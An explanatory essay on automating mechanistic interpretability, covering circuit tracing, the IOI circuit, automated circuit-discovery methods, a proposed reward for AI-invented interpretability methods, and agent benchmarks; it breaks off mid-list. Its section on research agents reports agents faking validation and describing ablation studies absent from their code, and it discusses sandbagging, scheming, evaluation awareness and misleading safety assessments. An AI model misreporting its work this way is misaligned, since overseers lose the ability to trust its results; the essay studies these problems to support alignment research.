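# Automated mechanistic interpretability as a milestone towards automating alignment research

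## What is circuit tracing, and what would it mean to automate it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by working out the computation inside the network. It is needed because developers design a training process, which then sets millions or billions of numerical weights that no person chose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) proposes a practical test of understanding: knowing a network's mechanisms should let a person predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely. Guessing the mechanisms from how people would do the same task is risky. One of the paper's examples is a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) using Fourier transforms, a method that researchers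 understood only in retrospect.

A circuit is a set of components in a neural network, and the connections between them, that together produce a particular behaviour. Circuit tracing means finding such a set and explaining what each part does. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities.

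The residual stream is a vector at each token position that every layer, from input to output, reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Because the final vector is a sum, the final score is also a sum (leaving aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step), so a researcher can work out how much each component contributed to it.

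Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and Elhage and colleagues divide each head into two parts. The QK ("query" and "key") part determines which positions the head reads from. It compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position up to that point and turns the matches into weights, called the head's attention pattern. The OV ("output" and "value") part determines what the head writes based on what it reads. The head adds Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ to the residual stream at position i, where xⱼ is the vector at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from the QK part, and W_O W_V is the OV matrix. For example, a head might have a QK part that selects earlier names and an OV part that raises the score of whichever name it selected.

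Attention heads in later layers read the output of heads in earlier layers. An earlier head can therefore change where a later head attends, by changing its queries or keys, or what information it moves, by changing its values.

The other components are the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately by passing its vector through many non-linear units called neurons. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their analysis and reported much less success in understanding them.

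Neurons and heads are convenient units but not very natural ones. Sharkey and colleagues point out that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and that heads have the same problem. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one attempt to find better units. An SAE is an auxiliary network that rewrites a vector of activations (the values a model computes on a given input) as a combination of a few directions from a very large learned set. Each direction is an SAE feature, and many of them match a recognisable concept.

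Researchers examine these parts with a fairly small set of tools. One is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream partway through the network. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) writes the result as softmax(W_U LN(h)), where h is the intermediate vector, LN is the final layer normalisation and W_U is the matrix that turns vectors into logits. This gives a provisional prediction of the next token, which a researcher can follow from layer to layer.

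The logit lens only observes the model's computation, while activation patching intervenes in it. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a component's output with its output from another prompt, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures how the answer changes. Steering is another intervention, which adds a chosen direction, such as an SAE feature, to the model's activations. If the researcher has interpreted the direction correctly, the model's writing should change accordingly.

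### An invented trace

In an invented example, a model completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct name is Mary, and the score is Mary's logit minus John's, which is 3.0. Three components contribute directly to this score: an early head A, a late head B and an MLP layer. The researcher then patches A, replacing its output with its output from a sentence with other names, and measures each component's contribution again.

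| Component | Ordinary run | With A patched |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Head B | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| MLP layer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.0 | 0.9 |

A makes the smallest direct contribution to the score of the three, so a researcher who kept only the top two would discard it. But when the patch removes A's normal output, the total falls by 2.1, and 2.0 of that fall is in B's part, which shows that A affects the score mainly through B.

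Ranking the components by patching instead captures A's full effect but doesn't show that A feeds B. Suppose that patching B removes its whole 2.4 and patching the MLP removes its 0.5. The effects of B, A and the MLP are then 2.4, 2.1 and 0.5. These add up to 5.0, although the score is only 3.0, because the 2.0 that passes from A through B is counted twice. To establish that A feeds B, the researcher has to change only what B receives from A and leave A's other effects alone. In this model, the total should then fall from 3.0 to 1.0. That result still wouldn't show whether A changed where B attends or what B copied.

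Tracing connections also takes many more experiments than ranking components. GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, so a ranking covers 156 items. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) represented the same model as a graph with about 32,000 connections and searched it for circuits.

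### The circuit for indirect object identification

The field's standard result from human researchers resembles the invented trace, but on a larger scale. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences like the one above with the name of the person who receives something. Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56. One simple way to do the task is to list the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads, in seven classes, that carry out something close to this procedure.

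Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Their method, path patching, changes what a head sends along selected routes and recomputes everything downstream, which is the experiment needed to test the A-to-B connection. Three heads stood out for raising the score through routes that run straight to the logits. These heads attend strongly to the right name and copy it. When the team passed name vectors through the heads' OV matrices, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these Name Mover Heads. Two other heads, the Negative Name Mover Heads, lower the score of the name they attend to.

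The next question was why the Name Movers attend to Mary and not to John. Path patching into their queries identified four S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for subject, here John). Patching those four heads shifted the Name Movers' attention towards John. These heads correspond to A. They receive the information that John has occurred before, and where, from Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads. The Induction Heads depend on Previous Token Heads.

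Wang and colleagues discovered the seventh class by accident. They removed all the Name Movers at once to check for missed copies, and the score fell by only 5% because other heads, the Backup Name Movers, took over the job. These heads do little of this work in an ordinary run, so an experimenter who tests components one at a time can miss them, or can underestimate how much a Name Mover matters because a backup compensates for its removal.

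Wang and colleagues tested the explanation for faithfulness, minimality and completeness. For faithfulness, they knocked out all the attention heads outside the circuit, and the model kept 87% of its score. For minimality, they showed that each head changes the result by at least 1% of the score in some suitable setting. For completeness, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and checked whether the two still agreed. They agreed after random removals and after removals of whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09 logits, most of the original score. The study also left the MLP layers unexplained, although knocking out all of them after the first destroys the behaviour.

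So the field's best-known circuit is a well-tested but partial account. This matters for evaluating AI agents, because tests of their skill often use circuits published by human researchers as the answer key. Researchers also still routinely use IOI. For example, *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) tests GPT-2 small on IOI, partly because a single-token answer makes success easy to score.

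### The stages of the work

The IOI study illustrates what an automated system would have to do. Someone first chooses a behaviour, which in practice means choosing a set of prompts, a second set for contrast, and a score. The contrast set partly determines what task is being studied. For example, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB* that replacing a name in an IOI sentence with a random name changes the task to choosing the right name over a random one, which is not quite the same as producing the right name.

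The next step is localisation, which means finding which components and connections matter. Explanation then describes what each one does and how they work together. For example, localisation might find that head 9 in layer 9 matters, and explanation would add that this head copies the name it attends to. Validation tests the explanation in ways that it could fail. Last, someone uses the result to predict a failure, detect a fault or change the model. Wang and colleagues made a modest attempt to predict a failure. If the circuit depends on spotting the repeated name, a sentence that repeats both names should confuse it. On such sentences, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. They conceded that a person could have thought of those sentences without knowing the circuit.

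In practice, researchers repeat these stages with different prompts or levels of detail until they judge the explanation satisfactory.

### What algorithms had already automated

Ordinary algorithms had automated much of localisation before AI agents took up this work. Conmy and colleagues designed one, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), to replace the long series of patching experiments. A person still supplies the prompts, the contrast prompts, the graph of components and a threshold τ. The algorithm starts from the full graph and visits the components in order from output to input. At each component, it tries cutting every incoming connection in turn by replacing its value with the one from the contrast prompt. It then measures how much further this moves the output probabilities from those of the intact model, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two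 distributions. If the increase is below τ, the algorithm removes the connection permanently; otherwise it keeps it. The connections that remain at the end form the circuit.

On the "Greater-Than" task, where GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five component types they had identified. But ACDC missed the Negative Name Movers in IOI unless the threshold was very small, and its results varied with the choice of score and of contrast prompts. Conmy and colleagues warn that the human-found circuits they used to grade ACDC probably contain superfluous connections and lack some important ones.

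ACDC needs a separate experiment for each connection, which takes a lot of compute in large models. Attribution patching estimates each connection's effect instead. If a is a component's activation, δ the change that a patch would make to it, and M the score, then the true effect is M(a + δ) − M(a), and the estimate is the gradient of M at a, multiplied by δ. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) scored every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass, and recovered known circuits better on average than ACDC did.

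The estimate assumes that the score responds linearly, which is often false. In the invented trace, if A works by changing where B attends, its influence passes through the softmax in B's attention, where the effect of a change can be out of proportion to its size. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the network downstream of the patched component. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so a correction based only on the component made the estimates worse. Zhang and Wang instead screen all the estimates with little compute, flag those with a large second-order term, and correct only those. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a multi-step version of the correction reduced the error by up to 82%.

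Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare such methods on equal terms. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, on four language models. The basic quantity is faithfulness, the share of the model's score that a circuit recovers when everything outside it carries values from the contrast prompt:

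f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the difference in logits between two answers, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component patched. In the invented trace, if the fully patched network scores zero, a circuit of A and B without the MLP recovers 2.5 of 3.0, so f is about 0.83. Any method can score well by keeping almost every component, so MIB computes f at many circuit sizes and summarizes the resulting curve in two ways. CPR is the area under the curve, and is higher for circuits that perform the task well. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, and is lower for circuits that match the full model, including the parts that work against the right answer, with 0 being a perfect score.

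The best method overall was a refinement of attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps between the two inputs. On IOI in the largest model, Llama-3.1 8B, its CMD rounded to 0.00, compared with 0.74 for random circuits. On the harder science questions, the lowest CMD from any method was 0.18. Methods that choose whole components instead of individual connections did poorly, because choosing a component also includes all its outgoing connections.

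Exact patching, which measures each connection's effect instead of estimating it, gave a more surprising result. It scored 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, another small model, where the best method scored 0.01. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching may have done poorly because it needs so much compute that they could only run it on fewer examples. They also suggest a more basic problem, which the Backup Name Movers posed too, that the effect of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

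High faithfulness is also weaker evidence than it looks. MIB includes one model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, which provides a ground truth for comparison. The best method scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation of circuit connections from the rest. That is good enough to guide a search, but a later stage would still need to catch many errors. In a separate track on locating individual concepts, SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons.

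*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition in which three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track. One team averaged the scores of several methods and raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 for MIB's best all-round method. (Values above 1 are possible because a circuit without the negative heads can outperform the full model.) Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign from sample to sample.

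These methods all automate localisation. People still largely chose the behaviour, explained the parts and decided what to do with the answer, and validation was automatic only where a fixed score could stand in for it. Language models did label individual neurons and SAE features, but according to Haklay and colleagues, people decided which experiments to run in that work. In an AI agent, a language model chooses the experiments itself, runs them with software tools, and revises its hypothesis based on the results. Haklay and colleagues built such an agent for the explanation stage, assuming the circuit is already known, and at first sight its answers looked competitive with those of human experts.

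### Milestones, indicators and alignment research

"Automating circuit tracing" can therefore mean two things. In the narrow sense, a person specifies a behaviour and a program returns a list of connections for it. Programs that do this existed by 2023. In the full sense, a system would start with a model and a concern about it, choose what to study, and produce a tested explanation that somebody can act on. Hopes that AI will do alignment research depend on something like this full automation.

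Alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, and to check whether they do. It includes training methods, tests for deceptive or harmful behaviour, ways of supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors, and interpretability. Much of it does not involve circuits, so skill at tracing circuits may not carry over to that work.

A milestone is a level that someone reaches, while an indicator is a quantity that predicts something else. The chess computer Deep Blue reached a milestone when it beat the world champion in 1997, but for years afterwards strength at chess was a poor indicator of what computers could do with ordinary language. Similarly, an agent that could trace and explain a new circuit as well as an expert would have reached a milestone in interpretability, whatever else it could do. The interpretability gap, which is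 the distance between agents' and experts' scores, would be an indicator only if changes in it went along with changes in how much other alignment research the same systems can do. Checking that requires measuring both on a range of AI systems.

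## Why might interpretability be automated before other alignment research?

Interpretability might be automated before other alignment research mainly because a computer can check some interpretability work without a human expert. An AI agent with a reliable score can try many ideas, keep the ones that work and train on the results. Without a score, a person has to judge each attempt, and people are slow and sometimes wrong.

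Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute give the fullest version of this argument in *Prospects for Alignment Automation*, a post published in March 2025. They ask which alignment research AI systems could take over if those systems roughly matched research scientists at leading AI companies on well-defined projects of about a month. They choose interpretability because they think researchers can verify progress in it automatically. They see no good reason to assume that fields without such a check would be automated on the same timetable.

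The order matters to them because methods from automated interpretability could become part of stronger safeguards for later AI systems. Developers may be able to control AI systems for a time by monitoring and restricting their behaviour, and AI could automate interpretability during that time.

### The argument and its reward

Pfau and Irving define interpretability broadly, as any white-box method (one that uses a model's weights and activations) that improves on black-box methods, which use only inputs and outputs. The definition doesn't mention circuits. They then make three claims:

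- A successful new method would save time on downstream tasks, which are questions about how a model's outputs depend on its inputs.
- Researchers can collect a suitable set of these tasks without first making progress in interpretability.
- Once the tasks provide a reward, AI systems can search for methods that increase it, much as they already make predictable progress with more compute on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems.

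The argument depends mostly on the claim about collecting tasks. If grading a method required the correct explanation of the model, researchers would need good interpretability before they could automate it. On a downstream task, they can instead grade the method against the model's behaviour. They can also measure whether a method helps on a task without settling the field's long-running disagreement over what features are and how to extract them. *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, one researcher's account from December 2024, complains about this disagreement.

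Pfau and Irving write the reward as

R = E_{t∼T} [ R_t ( E_{x∼t} [ I(x, t, v_{I,M}) ] ) ]

M is the model under study, and I is a candidate interpretability method, written as code. Running I on M's weights and activations produces v_{I,M}, a reusable description of the model, much as training an SAE produces a set of features. T is the collection of tasks, t is one task, x is an input from t, R_t is the scoring rule for t, and E is an average. The method therefore has to describe the model once, before it is applied to any task, and then score well across many tasks. A linear probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the activations, would usually score poorly because it serves only the task it was built for.

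An AI research agent, M1, develops methods using training tasks. A second AI agent, the execution agent M2, tests each method on held-out tasks that M1 has never seen, attempting every task once unaided and once with the method and its description of the model. The reward increases with how much the method improves performance and how much computation it saves.

This comparison is necessary because M2 could solve many of the tasks without any interpretability, given enough compute, so judging the method by its raw score would credit it with M2's own ability. Pfau and Irving therefore want tasks on which the best possible white-box method beats the best possible black-box one. Their protocol measures something slightly different: the improvement over M2's unaided performance, which would make a mediocre method look good if M2 were weak.

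There is some evidence that white-box methods, which use a model's internals, can help with practical work. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes Anthropic's misalignment tests on one of its Sonnet models. The model showed no misalignment, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. The researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user. Subtracting that difference seemed to stop the model from treating the evaluation as a test, which made the evaluation usable again. The example is weaker evidence for circuit tracing, since the researchers needed only two kinds of prompt and a subtraction.

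### One task through the protocol

One of Pfau and Irving's example tasks uses prompts that give several worked examples before a problem, such as a coding exercise that a program can grade. The task is to predict each worked example's Shapley value, its share of the credit for the model's performance. This value is how much adding the example raises the model's score, averaged over every order in which the examples could be added.

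In a hypothetical case, the model solves 40% of the problems with no examples, 60% with only example A, 50% with only example B, and 62% with both. A adds 20 points if it is added first and 12 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 16. B adds 10 points if it is added first and 2 if it is added second, so its value is 6. The values sum to 22 points, the full improvement from using both examples.

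With ten examples there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible subsets, so testing each subset on 200 problems takes 204,800 runs of the model. That is a lot of compute, but researchers only have to do it once and can then grade any number of methods against the same results.

Suppose this is one of the held-out tasks. M1 has practised on other tasks, such as predicting which of N training samples would most improve a model. M1 writes a program that extracts features from M and records how attention heads move them between positions. The program runs once on M, and the system stores the result.

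M2 first attempts the Shapley task unaided. It tests random subsets for 5,000 runs, and its estimates have a correlation of 0.80 with the true values. It then tries again with the stored description, which helps it guess which examples the model is using, and reaches 0.85 with computation equivalent to 500 runs. The 0.05 gain in correlation and the 90% reduction in computation both count towards M1's reward. The system averages the rewards from all the held-out tasks, updates M1 and starts another round. If the description had neither improved the correlation nor reduced the computation, the reward would have been zero, even if the description had contained a correct circuit diagram.

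A good task has an answer that is hard to predict from behaviour and easy to check, and interpretability could in principle speed up the task. Pfau and Irving don't think every task has to meet all these conditions. A program can discard tasks whose answers it can't easily check, while tasks that fail the other conditions only make learning less efficient.

They guess that about 25 tasks would be enough for training, validation and test sets, which seems like a small number. M1 never sees the validation tasks, but the system repeatedly uses scores on them to update M1 and choose the best method, so the methods can gradually overfit to them. Only the test set would then give an independent result, and it would have only about eight tasks if the split were even. Success on eight tasks would be weak evidence that a method works in general.

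### Two ways to reward a good explanation

Pfau and Irving call this design the generalisation frame, because a method has to help with tasks that M1 hasn't seen. They also describe a regularisation frame, based on work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies mathematical accounts of what neural networks do. It rewards explanations for being compact as well as accurate. In its simplest form, this idea is the minimum description length principle, which prefers the explanation with the smallest total of

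L(explanation) + L(observations | explanation)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, and the second is the number needed to describe whatever the explanation doesn't predict. A good explanation has a small total. A table listing a model's output for every input predicts everything but is enormous, while "the model completes sentences" is very short but predicts almost nothing.

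If researchers found a sufficiently general version of this score, they could compare circuits with quite different kinds of explanation, such as decompositions of a model's weights. A single downstream task might then be enough, because the penalty on length would discourage a method from memorising answers. The generalisation frame uses held-out tasks to discourage memorisation.

Pfau and Irving think the generalisation frame is more likely to succeed because it doesn't depend on a theoretical breakthrough. It only needs a reward that favours useful methods in practice. However, the reward has to weigh computation against performance. They think the approach could fail if this weighting must be very precise, because finding it by trial and error could take too many resources.

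### What the search might produce

The post gives credences for where progress would stall for a year after the automated search first finds algorithms that score far above human-developed methods on the reward.

| Credence | Result of the search |
|---|---|
| 5% | A full decompilation of the network, in terms that correspond to human concepts |
| 35% | Generalised circuits, features or similar structures that recover much of the network's performance, with perhaps a tenfold difference in compute left unexplained |
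| 25% | A collection of specialised networks and readouts that offers no systematic insight for human researchers |
| 15% | Improved black-box optimisation that beats interpretability on every reward used |
| 20% | Something else |

Pfau and Irving think full decompilation would be nearly enough to solve alignment. But on the figures given, a search that greatly outperforms human researchers is as likely to produce a systematic account of the network (40% across two results) as to produce specialised networks or black-box methods without one (also 40%). The post suggests that penalising longer descriptions could prevent the less informative results, which would bring back part of the regularisation frame.

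A commenter on the post asked whether the product would be interpretability at all, since the reward doesn't require a person to understand it. The reply was that it might not be an interpretability method in the current sense, but that the important points were that the method analysed the weights and that M2 could use the result without special training.

This makes the post's forecast different from the interpretability gap. AI could invent very useful white-box methods while still being worse than human experts at explaining a circuit. It could also explain circuits as well as those experts do and receive none of this reward, if its explanations didn't make any of the tasks easier.

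### What the reward leaves out

Pfau and Irving consider the 35% outcome most likely. In that case, developers would have a decomposition of the network that helped them predict its behaviour and that they could search for signs of danger.

The post is fairly optimistic about detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), because the structures that help researchers bring out a model's full capabilities probably overlap with those that distinguish deliberate from random failure. It is less optimistic about detecting scheming (pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate). If the hidden goal spans a period ten times longer than any input used in the search, there is no clear reason to expect the decomposition to capture it efficiently.

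Training directly on the safety problem would make the scoring unreliable. Finding inputs that make a model misbehave requires something to recognise the misbehaviour, usually an LLM judge. Pfau and Irving rule out LLM judges as optimisation targets because the search would learn the judge's biases instead of explaining the network. A finished method could still use a judge to look for bad inputs, but they are unsure how hard it could optimise against the judge before the same problem appeared.

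Developers already use LLM judges to guide alignment work. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay that discusses Anthropic's models, describes tests in which one model tries to make another misbehave and a third grades the exchange. It calls this measure very imperfect but the best available, and says it has helped in choosing fixes. People who consult a score when making decisions optimise for it less strongly than an automated search would, but repeated decisions can still favour fixes that improve the score more than the model's behaviour.

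Some alignment problems don't have even an imperfect metric. Pfau and Irving mention power-seeking and corrigibility, which is whether an AI system accepts correction from people. Much of the research on these problems consists of turning vague concerns into precise questions. A metric would be one result of that work, so researchers can't write one down in advance.

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) also argues that the main bottleneck is human judgement about whether a formal question captures the right concern. AI is rapidly automating technical execution but can't yet replace this judgement, and Africa thinks this is unlikely to change within 18 months. Interpretability also requires some of this judgement, because someone has to choose the tasks in the reward and decide whether they represent what matters. But people could do this once and then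 let the search run.

Other parts of alignment also have problems with usable numerical scores. Automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that run alignment experiments with little human help, have since worked on some of them. The argument is therefore a reason to expect early automation of well-scored problems in general. It suggests interpretability will come first only if interpretability has more of these problems, or ones with better scores.

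### The forecast, updated to 2026

Pfau and Irving's timetable is for open-ended research, including inventing new approaches to interpretability. They expect automating this to require an AI system with a time horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours. A time horizon is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, they assumed that the horizon doubles every 100 to 250 days. From these assumptions, they estimated a 66% chance of automation between 2027 and 2030.

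The number of doublings needed is log₂(target horizon / current horizon). When the post appeared, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model, had a horizon of about one hour. Reaching 40 hours would take 5.3 doublings, and reaching 1,000 hours would take 10. The most optimistic combination of their assumptions gives September 2026 and the least optimistic gives early 2032, so their 66% interval leaves out both extremes.

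METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at "at least 16 hours". Reaching 40 hours from 16 takes about 1.3 doublings, and reaching 1,000 hours takes about 6. Both the AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimated in mid-2026 that horizons were doubling about every four months, although the Institute's figure was for an 80% success rate. At that rate, models would reach 40 hours around August 2026 and 1,000 hours around March 2028. With a doubling time of 250 days, they would reach 1,000 hours around spring 2030.

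The early end of that range has already passed, but METR's measurements can't establish whether a model has reached 40 hours. METR (2026) warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The starting point of "at least 16 hours" is also a lower bound, so the true value could be higher.

These horizons also may not apply to interpretability research. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with clear goals, whereas a researcher often has to decide what question to ask and which odd result to pursue. Pfau later argued in *Scalable oversight at Resolution* that even long tasks with clear goals are full of such decisions. An agent writing a new codebase has to choose what to plot and which patterns to report, and a person can't realistically check every choice. A model could have a long horizon on software tasks and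 still make these choices poorly.

Another problem is that the forecast uses the usual 50% success rate. An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if a program rejects its failures, because it can try again. But if a person has to find the mistakes in each 40-hour project, much of the time saved is lost. The forecast therefore depends on automatic checking, as does the rest of the argument.

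The target range is also uncertain. Pfau and Irving point out that a researcher may spend months on a paper, but that some of the work could happen in parallel, so perhaps only the longest sequence of dependent steps should count. However, a footnote in the post suggests a longer target, putting the time horizon for their reward two to four orders of magnitude above that of RE-Bench. Human experts had eight hours for RE-Bench problems, so if the footnote refers to task length, even two orders of magnitude means 800 hours, close to the top of the post's main range.

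Simpler work should be automated sooner. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes between automating a process that people have designed and automating research itself, including coming up with the ideas. It says that AI can already take over many safety processes of the first kind, but is much more sceptical about automating research. Running a known circuit-finding procedure on a new model is a process that people have designed, whereas Pfau and Irving's dates are for when AI has taken over the whole research process.

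### A "dream problem" for research agents

Interpretability may also be automated early for practical reasons. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025), a talk on joint work with Xiaoyan Bai and Ari Holtzman, calls the field "a dream problem" for research agents. Most of its experiments need only a model and some compute, so an agent doesn't have to wait for a laboratory. Researchers can test many of the claims causally, for example by ablating (removing) a component of the model. An agent also has plenty of existing software to use.

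Coding agents such as Claude Code could already look for a circuit in a model when asked, so Tan's argument doesn't require a new reward or a future AI system. Tan thought that by 2025 the harder problem was reviewing agents' work and deciding whether to trust it, and that getting them to run experiments was no longer the bottleneck.

The talk describes an agent whose "validation" on a problem similar to IOI only checked whether a component was on the agent's own list of source components, without running any real test. Other agents reported ablation studies that didn't appear in their code, or described non-causal checks as causal validation. Tan's group is building another agent, MechEvalAgent, to review such work.

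These failures show that many claims in a field can go untested even when tests are possible. The experiments may still be easy to run, and another program might catch many of the failures by reading the code or repeating the experiment.

### What a causal test can establish

Even a causal test may not show that an explanation is right. Suppose an agent patches head B in the invented trace from the previous section, sees the score fall, and concludes that B copies whichever name it attends to. The experiment shows that B affects the score on those prompts. But if the correct name always comes first in them, B might instead favour the first name in the sentence, and the patch would give the same result. To tell the two explanations apart, someone has to think of the alternative and test sentences with the names in the opposite order.

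Completeness is harder to check because the agent has to look for parts that the explanation leaves out. Testing one component at a time can miss some of these parts, such as the Backup Name Movers in IOI, and there are soon too many combinations of components to test.

An explanation may also be right for one model and task but fail elsewhere. Tan considers generalisation the most interesting and most difficult part of evaluation. Human reviewers disagree about whether it means that a method works on other tasks, that a finding holds in other models, or that a broader idea applies in similar settings. An automatic test has to use one of these meanings, so passing it might not satisfy a researcher who had another in mind.

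Whether an explanation is useful for safety depends on what people need to decide. A perfect account of how GPT-2 small completes sentences about Mary and John might not help anyone assess a larger model for deception. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Actionable Interpretability* (2026) argues that the field should judge its work by the decisions, interventions and improvements it makes possible. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) observes that current methods rarely connect understanding to action.

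Pfau and Irving's reward handles this better in one respect, because it tests whether a method helps on new tasks, where a mistaken account of the model would often fail. But *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability against black-box baselines at all, because doing so selects for work that beats the baseline, which may not be the work that produces understanding. Pfau and Irving seem to take a similar possibility seriously, since they put 25% credence on specialised networks with no systematic insight.

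The two arguments rely on different automatic checks, and both checks are limited. Causal tests directly check claims about a circuit but usually cover only a small part of an explanation. The proposed reward covers many tasks, but a method can score well on it without giving people an explanation. The case for early automation is therefore strongest for finding components that affect behaviour and for inventing methods that improve a fixed score, and weaker for deciding whether an explanation justifies trusting a model.

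Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. When nobody can fully check the output, confidence has to come partly from evaluating the AI system and how its developers trained it. Carlsmith finds some comfort in the fact that other fields face similar problems, which gives many people a reason to work on them.

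Irving had raised a related concern before the interpretability post. *Automation collapse*, an October 2024 post that Irving co-wrote, argues that if people validate automated alignment research through empirical tests, they will still have to do safety assurance work similar to what a human-written alignment method requires.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving argue that research agents could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments without intending to sabotage the work. They attribute this danger to the many alignment research tasks that are hard to supervise and have no clear standard of success.

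## How well can AI agents explain the parts of a circuit?

AI agents can explain the parts of small artificial circuits fairly well, and the best agent correctly described eight of ten parts in one circuit from an ordinary language model. Agents are less reliable at testing their own explanations. Most of the evidence comes from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli et al., 2026), which introduces AgenticInterpBench, a set of circuits with known explanations, and HyVE ("hypothesize, validate, explain"), an agent built to explain them.

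HyVE receives a list of the components in an already localised circuit and a few examples of the model's inputs and outputs. It must give each component a role label and a one-sentence description of what it does. It must also describe the task the whole circuit performs, which it is not told.

### Circuits with a known explanation

A language model may have memorised published circuits in training, a problem Haklay and colleagues raise about tests of a similar agent. Khan and colleagues avoid this problem by using models that other researchers built from a known explanation.

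Each of these models begins as a short program in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP layers can do. A compiler called Tracr converts the program into the weights of a transformer, with a known component for each step. But compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so an earlier benchmark, InterpBench, trained new transformers to match the compiled ones. The training procedure swaps a component's activation for its value on another input, makes the same swap in the compiled model, and adjusts the new model's weights until the two models respond alike. It also penalises contributions from components outside the circuit. The resulting "semi-synthetic" models have weights that resemble those of ordinary models, but researchers know their circuits.

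Khan and colleagues used 84 InterpBench models, leaving out two that perform indirect object identification (IOI) because agents might remember the published circuit. They traced all 163 components back to the RASP programs by hand, wrote a note on what each component does, and assigned it one of five tags.

| Tag | Component type | Role | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP layer | Transforms the value at each position | 72 |
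| Combiner | MLP layer | Merges two or more signals into one | 33 |
| Indicator | MLP layer | Gives a yes-or-no signal about a token | 15 |
| Aggregator | Attention head | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | 32 |
| Router | Attention head | Copies content from one position to another | 11 |

The tags are easier to guess than a choice among five options would normally be, because each tag occurs in only one type of component and the agent can see the component's type. Without running any experiments, an agent could call every MLP layer a mapper and every attention head an aggregator, and it would be right for 104 of the 163 components (64%).

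The circuits are also very small. They have between one and ten components, with an average of 1.94, and perform simple tasks such as counting, sorting and matching.

### One circuit through the loop

The paper's running example is a two-layer model called frac_prevs. At each position, it outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. The RASP program first marks each token 1 if it is an x and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to the current position. In the trained model, the first-layer MLP does the marking, and an attention head in the second layer, L1H2, does the averaging.

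HyVE works on one component at a time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its language model, it went through the first MLP as follows:

1. **Observe.** The agent wrote and ran code to compare the MLP's outputs for different tokens. The output for x was about 2.65 away from the outputs for other tokens, which were only 0.04 to 0.07 away from each other.
2. **Hypothesise.** It proposed that the MLP detects whether a token is x and writes the same signal at every position.
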